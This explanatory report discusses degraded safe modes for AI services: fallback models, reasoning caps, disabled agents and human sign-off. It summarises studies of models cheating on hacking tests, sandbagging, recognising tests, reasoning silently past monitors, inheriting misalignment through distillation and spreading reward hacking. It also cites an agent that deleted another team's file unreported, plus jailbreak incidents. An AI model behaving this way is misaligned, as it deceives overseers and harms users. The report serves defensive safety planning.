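# Degraded safe mode for AI: weaker models, disabled autonomy and human sign-off in an emergency

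## What a degraded safe mode is

A degraded safe mode is a temporary, restricted way of running AI services. A provider adopts it when it no longer trusts its strongest models but switching everything off would do too much damage. The mode has four controls. The provider sends requests to a weaker or older fallback model in place of the suspect one. It caps the reasoning budget, which is the amount of text a model may generate to work through a problem before it answers. It switches off agentic functions, which let a model act over many steps, for example by running code, browsing, sending messages or starting other agents. It also requires human sign-off, which means a named person must approve each consequential action before the system carries it out. An action is consequential if it is hard to reverse, has a large effect or affects anything outside the user's own workspace.

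A degraded safe mode falls between normal service and shutdown. During an emergency, a pharmacist whose software runs on such a service could still ask about a drug interaction and get a usable answer from a weaker model, but the software could no longer reorder stock overnight on its own. After a shutdown, the pharmacist would get nothing from the service. Disabling autonomy and requiring human sign-off overlap somewhat, since there would be little left to approve if every agentic function were off. Sign-off is for the functions that are too important for a provider to switch off.

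### How an AI service works

A model here is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected processing nodes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. Running the finished weights on a new request is called inference. Most businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. This makes a degraded safe mode possible, because the provider can change which weights process a request, how long they run and what they connect to without retraining. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, the provider cannot control the copies that others download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

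According to the same report, much of the recent gain in ability has come from using more computing power when a model is run. A reasoning model generates intermediate steps, called its written reasoning, before its final answer. An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. Software scans the model's output for commands, executes them and feeds back the results, repeatedly and often with nobody watching, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. A safety classifier is a separate, usually small model that scores requests or outputs for danger and can block them.

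In normal operation, a customer's software sends a request to the API, a classifier scores it, and a router passes it to a model. The model writes out its reasoning and then produces either an answer or an instruction to a tool, such as a command to run. Another classifier may score that output. If the output is an instruction, the tool carries it out and returns the result to the model. In a degraded safe mode, the router sends the request to the fallback model, and the reasoning stops sooner. Instructions to tools are either blocked or held until a person approves them.

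### Spacecraft safe mode

Engineers call it graceful degradation when a damaged system gives up its functions in a planned order instead of failing all at once. Spacecraft have done this for decades by entering "safe mode." NASA's *Initialization*, a chapter of the agency's software engineering handbook, requires a craft with a serious fault to put itself into a "safe, sustainable, ground-commandable" state. The craft must preserve vital resources such as power and heat, and keep at least an intermittent radio link to Earth with predictable timing. The state has to last until controllers can reasonably be expected to make contact, typically 14 days. In Popular Science's *How 'safe mode' protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS*, astronomer Sam Factor compares it to a house whose owners have gone away in winter, leaving the heating on but the lights and computer off.

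The Juno probe at Jupiter went into safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, about an hour before its closest approach and again 45 minutes after it. JPL, the NASA laboratory that manages the mission, describes the sequence in *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025). Each time, the craft rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth. It kept communication and power management running but left its science instruments off for the rest of the flyby. The mission team then took over, restored the fast data link and began investigating the cause, which they initially suspected was Jupiter's radiation belts.

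The machine enters safe mode by itself, but people decide when it leaves, and they can take their time. When the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter reset its computer for the fourth time in one year, controllers deliberately kept it in safe mode while they looked for the cause, according to JPL's *Spacecraft out of safe mode*. After each of the first three resets, the craft had been back in operation within days.

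The order in which a spacecraft shuts systems down depends on which ones it can spare and which might be broken. The U.S. Air Force's *Self aid in space* advises shedding electrical loads starting with the least critical. To guard against faults, it also recommends replacing a complicated task schedule with very simple instructions or none, and notes that a satellite may even turn off its computer, because software is sometimes the most error-prone part. For the same reason, under NASA's rule for repeated restarts, each new attempt relies on less of what the computer had stored before the fault, until the craft is back to a configuration that engineers fully know and have tested. Falling back to an older AI model is likewise a return to a system that engineers know better and have already tested.

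Safe modes can also fail. NASA's investigators traced the loss of the Lewis spacecraft to a flawed safe mode in the system that controlled its orientation. Its operators had relied on that mode without proof that it worked, and had not monitored the craft properly during the critical first phase of the mission. After the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt several backup copies of its file system at once, because the copies were identical. The craft might have needed those files to enter safe mode. A fallback AI model that shares a hidden flaw with the model it replaces could fail in the same way.

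A safe mode needs an extra precaution against hostile action. The Aerospace Corporation's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack* describes a "cyber-safe mode", in which a craft that detects a threat to the platform runs only validated software. Authentication and encryption stay on throughout, even if the craft shuts down other functions.

### The safe fallback proposal

A space probe in safe mode mostly loses observations, but an AI service may have customers who cannot wait 14 days for the next contact. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from this dependence. It describes a hypothetical world in which AI systems watch for card fraud, control hospital patients' doses, coordinate food supplies and run nuclear plants, mostly on servers that people still control. Shutting them down could cost millions of dollars or kill people.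 Leaving them on could be worse if, for instance, they were helping with a cyberattack. Developers have weak incentives to choose well, because they keep much of the profit from normal operation while society at large would suffer the harm from a catastrophe.

The author argues that governments and developers should be able to shut down AI systems more easily when the risk of extreme harm rises. They can if a tested substitute already exists, so the author wants regulators to make developers pay in advance to build and test one. Hospitals must have backup power for much the same reason. The author also wants a research field devoted to fallback, to keep the rules effective without making them needlessly heavy.

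The author acknowledges that the hospital comparison has two weaknesses. A hospital generator starts because the grid has failed, whereas people might shut down strong AI systems on purpose. It is also unclear what should replace those systems. The author suggests weaker, trustworthy models as a first answer and leaves the rest to later research.

Its worked example concerns GPT-5, which did not yet exist. A company uses the model, through OpenAI's API, to watch for cyber threats. OpenAI then receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack. It notifies customers who use the model for cyberdefence that it is falling back to GPT-4, and immediately routes their calls there, reformatting the prompts to suit the older model. OpenAI also makes its detector for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) more sensitive, and the customer puts human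 security experts on call to watch for threats alongside GPT-4. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may move other GPT-5 traffic as well. It restores GPT-5 once it has analysed and fixed the problem. Both companies agreed on and rehearsed all of these steps beforehand.

That last condition is the most important. Part of the motive for it was an episode a few weeks earlier, when GPT-4 began to produce nonsense and OpenAI took seven hours to fix it. That delay was tolerable for a start-up's chatbot but would not be for a critical service.

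The author had spent about 15 hours on the idea, called it "unconfident" and did not know how it ranked against other priorities in AI governance. Some of the doubts in the post are serious. A weaker model might be vulnerable to the same jailbreak as the strong one. After five years of possibly misaligned systems, the last model anyone could vouch for might be many generations back. The approach could be close to useless if powerful models come to run on machines that no provider controls. The post contains no experiment or cost estimate, so it is best read as a design sketch.

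### Deployment corrections

Some months earlier, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had set out a fuller list of what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after its release. The paper drew on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and sorted the options into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Place in a degraded safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users; keep access for an approved list | Optional addition |
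| Access frequency limits | Cap prompts per hour, calls to other software or the number of users | Optional addition |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs; shorten the text a model can take in at once; limit autonomy | Agentic functions off |
| Use case restrictions | Ban high-stakes applications; offer narrower models; limit tool use | Agentic functions off |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut its power; destroy it | Withdrawal of the suspect model, with a fallback model in its place |

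The mode therefore draws on the last three categories, but fits them loosely. The taxonomy has no reasoning cap, because reasoning models became prominent only later, and no entry for human sign-off. The closest entry to sign-off is the limit on autonomy, which can restrict a model to answering questions when it would otherwise carry out tasks. On fallback, O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to work out in advance what their customers will use during an interruption. They also warn that a developer may have to pull earlier versions too, if it cannot tell whether going back would solve the problem.

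O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to mix these tools. They wanted more than an off switch because shutdown is more likely than a targeted limit to break customers' applications, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days, but few other products depended on either. A company whose model is built into thousands of other products will hesitate to shut it down. Perhaps the best argument for a middle setting is that a provider that has one may act on weaker evidence, and so earlier. This applies only when the developer controls access to the model, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models.

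A bill in Congress now uses their vocabulary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, contains a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Its steps range from throttling a system to shutting it down, and include disabling a capability, moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, and suspending the system. Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring the graduated steps, including the move to a backup. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress sits.

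### Misuse and misalignment as triggers

A provider may distrust a model because of misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person wants something harmful and the model supplies it, perhaps after a jailbreak. In misalignment, an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. An ordinary bug is a third possibility, and undoing the last update may fix it. Lieu and his co-sponsor could point to recent incidents of both misalignment and misuse. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* recounts the first, in which two OpenAI models caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The second was a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led to the model's withdrawal in June 2026.

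The same control may have to meet different requirements in the two cases. A fallback model, for example, could be adequate in one and not in the other. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary Company C, whose model has begun to give out dangerous information, including a way to develop airborne rabies, because attackers have learned to get past its filters. The company withdraws the model and moves its safety-critical customers to less capable systems or human operators. A weaker model is adequate there if it lacks the knowledge needed to make the virus. In the GPT-5 example, OpenAI must have grounds to believe that GPT-4 will not join the plot.

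The difference between misuse and misalignment matters even more for restrictions on users. In another imaginary case in *Deployment corrections*, a company caps prompts per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy firms. This exemption is sensible against misuse because those customers are not the attackers, though Company C rejected a similar one for fear that attackers would hack into the approved accounts. It is close to backwards when the problem is misalignment, because the model itself is the danger and the exemption could leave it running at full strength on an energy grid, one of the last places anyone would want it.

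The value of human sign-off also depends on whether the threat is misuse or misalignment. A user who wants to do harm will approve the harmful step, so under misuse someone else has to be the approver. Under misalignment, an honest user is a real check on the model, provided the user understands what the action would do. Classifiers can find evidence of misuse in the request itself, such as a request to design a pathogen, but a misaligned agent may do damage during an innocent task, and then only its outputs and actions could reveal the problem.

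The U.S. House of Representatives bill treats misconduct by an AI system more strictly than misuse by people. Its emergency powers depend on a "covered incident", defined mostly by the AI system's conduct: hiding a capability from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. The bill addresses misuse mainly through a milder requirement that companies be able to suspend accounts that break the law or the terms of service.

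In the first hours, a provider may not know which trigger it is facing. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* includes a mixed case in which a weak, misaligned AI runs autonomously on someone else's server and calls a much stronger model through its API. To the provider, this looks like a customer misusing the service, and the strong model is only doing as asked. The provider can weaken the model and cut its tools before it knows the cause, because both steps reduce the harm from either misuse or misalignment. Exemptions for trusted customers should wait until someone has ruled out misalignment.

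## Choosing the model that keeps running

A provider that has not picked a fallback model before an emergency will have to pick one within hours, with little evidence. It would do better to test candidates in advance against five requirements. A good fallback lacks the dangerous capability that caused the alarm, has a good record of behaviour, is easy to monitor, does not share the suspect model's fault, and has already done the job in a rehearsal. Being weak helps a model meet some of these requirements, but it may not help with others and can even make them harder to meet.

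### Dangerous capabilities

Evaluators measure a dangerous capability by setting tasks that require it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes typical hacking tests, in which a model must find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, by exploiting security holes or taking compiled programs apart. A provider can compare how many of these tasks the suspect model and the candidate each solve, but it also needs to know what attackers could do without either model. Anthropic therefore proposes, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to grade a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.

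A weaker model is not necessarily safer, as Anthropic's own case shows. In the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, Amazon researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight less capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Switching to any of them would not have removed the ability that caused the alarm.

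Anthropic had an interest in this result because it supported the case for lifting the restrictions. The comparison also covers only one exploit. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic rates it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An older model might therefore be a sound fallback against a long, difficult attack but offer no protection against a simple one. A provider has to test candidates on the exact behaviour that caused the alarm and, separately, on the worse behaviour it fears might follow.

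Test scores can be too high or too low. They are too high when models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. When not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. They passed the others by, for example, looking up published solutions or reading the flag from the testing system's own files. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an inflated score errs toward caution, since it may lead a provider to reject a harmless candidate. It can still distort a comparison between two candidates if one cheats much more than the other.

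A score that is too low is worse, because the provider may rely on a model that is more dangerous than it looks. A score can be too low because the evaluators did not try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), AISI evaluated ten methods of detecting it. One team prepared a set of models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly.

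A weak model and a strong one imitating it may give the same answers, which makes it hard to choose a fallback from test results alone. Providers also know how large their own models are and how much computing power went into training them, and a very small model is less able to hide its capabilities. They can also train a copy of the candidate on correct solutions before testing it. In AISI's exercise, training on a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score does not prove sandbagging. The provider can still go by the higher score, because it mainly wants to know what the candidate can do. It should be equally suspicious of the results of every test in which a low score is a pass.

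### Record of misbehaviour

A model's record includes its behavior in service and in standard tests. The AI security firm Gray Swan launched one such test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It ranks 20 models by how often their agents engage in reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

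| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

On these figures, switching to a weaker model would affect the rate of cheating very differently at different companies. OpenAI could move users from Astra to the cheaper Sol with almost no change in the rate. If Anthropic went back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, the rate would more than triple. At Google, moving from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise it almost eightfold. These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is still well below the rate for Opus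 5, though that rate is also uncertain.

Weaker models don't always behave worse, either. In its hacking tests, AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability rose. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly influence cheating. A provider can therefore predict little about a model's behaviour from its name or size, and has to check each candidate.

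Such rates depend heavily on how well the auditors look. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while Kouremetis later found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The first figure is a share of all logs and the second a share of successful runs, but that difference cannot account for a gap this large. NIST warned that its figures show what its detection tool caught and are not an absolute claim about any model. A model with few recorded offences may just have had less thorough auditors. This is especially likely for old models, because developers tested them before anyone was looking hard for cheating.

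Another bias favours new models. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers that evaluators hope for. Some of the difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 could therefore come from better test recognition, or just as easily from better training, and nobody can tell which from the rates alone.

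The rates also don't measure how much harm each offence does. AISI points out that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because stronger models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. A fallback that often takes petty shortcuts might then be preferable to a strong model that cheats rarely but disastrously. The type of misbehaviour matters too. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That result may be more relevant than the cheating rate for a fallback that summarises incoming email. A provider that has switched off most agentic functions can also tolerate a higher cheating rate, since the model has fewer chances to act on its shortcuts.

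### Monitorability

Monitorability is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists actions, outputs and "other available evidence" as material a monitor can examine. For reasoning models, the written reasoning is often the most useful evidence. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers measured monitorability by having another model, the monitor, judge whether misbehaviour had occurred. They multiplied the share of bad runs the monitor caught by the share of good runs it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores zero because it never clears a good one.

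Weaker models do better on this requirement. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, though it needed more computing power. A small fallback model could therefore be a good choice if the provider lets it reason at length, but a tight limit on its reasoning would remove part of that advantage.

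Stronger models need to write less down. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and estimated how long a strong student would need for the hardest problems they could solve. The estimate was about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The models themselves needed far less time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

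OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the change mostly to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can reason better without writing anything down. draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), which collects evidence from several sources, reports the same relationship.

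Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped" model, which runs data through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This adds computation that never appears as text. If OpenAI is right about the causes, the decline is a by-product of the progress that makes models more useful, so an older model should usually be easier to monitor than its successor.

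This tendency has exceptions. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in ordinary use. Older models can also leave gaps in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each step, and AISI found that it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that counted as cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. A monitorability score also depends on which monitor produced it. If a provider uses one of its strongest models as the monitor when qualifying a candidate, the score may be worthless in an emergency in which the provider no longer trusts that model either.

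A provider can make a candidate model easier to monitor in advance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for written reasoning that is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less useful to monitors, and monitorability improved in all three. However, the extra training produces a new model, so the developer would have to repeat the tests of capability and behaviour, and the model would lose some of the benefit of a long record in service.

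### Inherited faults

The provider can check a candidate for the suspect model's fault by rerunning the requests that exposed the fault. It can rule out a candidate that also misbehaves, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence that the candidate is free of the fault, because the fault may appear only in rare circumstances or the model may recognise the test. The provider therefore also needs to know which starting weights the candidate came from, what data its developers used and which other models helped to train it.

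A training mistake can affect a whole family of models. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded written reasoning while training GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two of its "mini" models. It tries to avoid doing this because it could make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. If the damage had been serious, a user of GPT-5.4 Instant could not have avoided it by going back one version or switching to a mini model. GPT-5.5 was unaffected, so the newer model would have been the safe choice.

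Faults can also spread through distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to make small models that perform almost as well as large ones. A teacher can pass on a fault through bad examples in its output, which developers could try to filter out. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may not be enough. They gave a teacher model a liking for owls, had it produce only sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls.

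The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none from the original model.

The explanation lies in the weights that teacher and student start from. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and the teacher's extra training changes them by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, its first step changes its weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it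 by the teacher's own change:

$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. It moves the student some way towards that change unless the change happens to have no effect on the teacher's output for that input. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also give the student a little of the teacher's preference for owls. The argument doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, because the same change to its weights would have a different effect.

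The experiments mostly fit this account. Traits did not spread when teacher and student came from different base models, or when the student read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them. Traits did spread between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have different names but reportedly began from the same weights. A provider therefore cannot rely on product names to identify related models.

The evidence on subliminal learning is limited. The mathematical result covers a single small training step, whereas real training takes a great many. The experiments used student models trained only on one teacher's output, while a commercial model learns from a mixture of sources. They show that a hidden fault can pass between closely related models, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The evidence still favours a fallback that has different starting weights and has never learned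 from the suspect model's output. A model from another company would usually have different starting weights, though it could still have picked up the same fault from similar public data.

Training order also helps with the choice. A model finished before the suspect one existed cannot have learned anything from it. But developers may have trained the suspect model on the older model's output, in which case the fault could have come from the older model.

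### Rehearsal in the role

An untested fallback model could fail when the provider needs it, as the Lewis spacecraft's safe mode did. To test a candidate, the provider can send it copies of real requests, with the restrictions of the degraded safe mode in place, and compare its answers with those that customers received. The provider can also briefly move all of its traffic to the candidate to find out whether the servers can cope. Deliberate underperformance is less of a worry in these tests, because a low score makes the model less likely to be chosen.

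Anthropic already falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 when its classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. This gives Anthropic constant practice in switching models, but only on an unusual sample of requests that the classifier judged risky. Success with those requests would not show that Opus 4.8 could handle everything Fable 5 does in, for example, a hospital.

Realistic testing is harder when the candidate uses tools. The test has to simulate the tools' results, because an agent that handles copies of real orders must not place the orders twice. According to AIAIAI.FYI, inconsistencies in simulated data can reveal to a model that it is in a test.

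Tests of a single agent can also mislead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

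In an emergency, a fallback model may take over half-finished work from the model that its provider has stopped trusting, along with notes and code that contain that model's shortcuts. Even a fallback that has behaved well until then might start taking shortcuts too. Vaid's experiments also suggest that wiping the shared record halfway through would come too late. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. It would be safer to start new copies of the fallback model with a clean record and have a person check any work that must carry over. The rehearsal should include some work that contains shortcuts, to see how the fallback handles it.

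### Three candidates

The previous flagship was doing the whole job until recently, so customers' software probably still works with it and its provider knows many of its faults. But it is also the candidate most likely to retain the dangerous capability. Opus 4.8 could both find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and produce the exploit demonstration. The previous flagship may share data, training methods or even starting weights with its successor, and it may behave worse, as Opus 5's cheating rate suggests. It is a good choice when investigators can trace the fault to something that developers changed only in the newest model. Without such evidence, the previous flagship could have the same problem.

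A small current model is cheap to run, probably already has customers and may be easy to monitor if it has room to reason. Its limited ability makes it attractive when the danger is misuse that requires great skill, though Haiku 4.5's success with the exploit shows that the provider must test whether the model lacks that skill. Small models also vary widely in behaviour. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are both cheaper alternatives to their makers' strongest models, but their cheating rates are 1.1% and 62.8%. The main objection to a small model is that its developers may have distilled it from the suspect flagship. If they did, it is one of the worst choices when the danger is misalignment, even if it passes every behavioural test.

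A two-year-old model, from late 2024, probably has the least dangerous capabilities of the three and the least ability to reason silently. It predates the flagship, so it cannot have learned from it. But it is probably poorly protected against misuse. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. An old model may also be too limited for some work, and it can serve as a fallback only if the provider has kept it running and tested it recently.

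Another reason to choose the old model while the cause is still unknown is that its main weakness is easier to repair. If the provider still trusts a current safety classifier, it can put that classifier in front of the old model to block many jailbreaks. It has no comparable way to remove a hidden fault that a newer model may have inherited. For work the old model cannot do, the provider could use the previous flagship with its agentic functions off until investigators find the cause.

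## Moving users to the weaker model

A provider that has chosen a fallback model still needs a safe way to hand work over to it. Control engineers have a design for this called the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something dangerous. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) writes in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* that the design aims to keep the safety of the simple part while gaining the features of the complex one.

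### The Simplex architecture

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two programs for sorting a list: a slow one that engineers have proved correct, and a fast one that nobody has managed to prove anything about. The system runs the fast program first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A checker then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

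Aircraft are harder because engineers may be unable to tell from a command alone whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks the state the command would lead to. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the command goes through. If not, a monitor rejects it and the simple controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. The normal controller should keep the plane within the limits in which the secondary one could fly it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the monitor can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable.

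Sha asks engineers to prove three things: that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. An AI provider with enough spare servers could come close to guaranteeing timely answers. But it cannot prove that the fallback works correctly, because a weaker language model is still a large neural network, far too complex to fill the role of the slow sorting program. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal proofs about such models run into severe problems of scale and specification.

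In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's 2001 paper, Foo writes that reliability depends mainly on having a simple, dependable core, and less on building the two parts differently. An AI provider has no simple core available, so it has to rely more on differences between the two models and on the fallback's record in service. The 747's control laws had a record of more than 25 years in use, but they were also simple enough for engineers to understand.

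The monitor is weaker as well. Engineers can calculate which combinations of speed and angle an aircraft can recover from, but they have no such calculation for an email or a change to a company's database. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a way to check the changes that AI agents make to cloud systems, acknowledges that its checks on meaning are still probabilistic. A fallback model also can't take back a message that the strong model has already sent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such safety designs to language models an open question.

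### One request to Fable 5

Anthropic has had a fallback from Fable 5 in place since the model's launch in June 2026. It is meant to prevent misuse and works on one request at a time.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers first check every request together with everything else the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and data from connected services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The classifiers look for offensive hacking, much of the biology that has both good and harmful uses, and some specialised work on building large AI models. They also block attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and no other model answers those requests.

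Claude Opus 5 has a similar two-stage protection. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads the model's activations (the numbers its network computes while processing a request) and passes anything suspicious to a second stage.

The category of a blocked request determines where it goes next. Anthropic currently sends hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology or AI development to Opus 5. In its own apps this happens automatically unless the user turns it off. A business that uses the API has to set up the fallback itself, and until it does, its software receives only a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes three methods: the API can retry the request within the same call, Anthropic's code library can retry it, or the developer can write the retry. Developers can accept the recommended model or choose another from a permitted list.

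Developers can easily leave gaps in this setup. A refusal arrives with the code that normally means success, so a monitoring system that counts errors will miss it. If an agent calls another model from inside one of its tools, that call does not inherit the fallback setting.

Moving a conversation to another model mostly involves removing material. The API rejects a request at the start if any fallback model the developer has named lacks a feature the request uses. Most fallback models can't read the stored reasoning of the model they replace, so the API drops it. Developers must also remove certain unfinished instructions to tools before they continue the conversation. The user's prompt stays the same, even if its author wrote it with Fable's behavior in mind.

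If the block comes before Fable has produced any text, Opus starts from the beginning. If it comes partway through an answer that is streaming to the user, Opus continues from Fable's text. When the API delivers answers in one piece, it discards Fable's partial text and Opus starts over. Continuing from Fable's text may be acceptable when the concern is a malicious user, but when the concern is the model itself, it violates Sha's first condition, because the trusted model would be building on the suspect model's words. A degraded safe mode should discard the suspect model's partial text.

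In the apps, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and so knows to check the weaker model's work more carefully. The conversation stays with Opus until the user selects Fable again. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard against some work on AI development, but after protests it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

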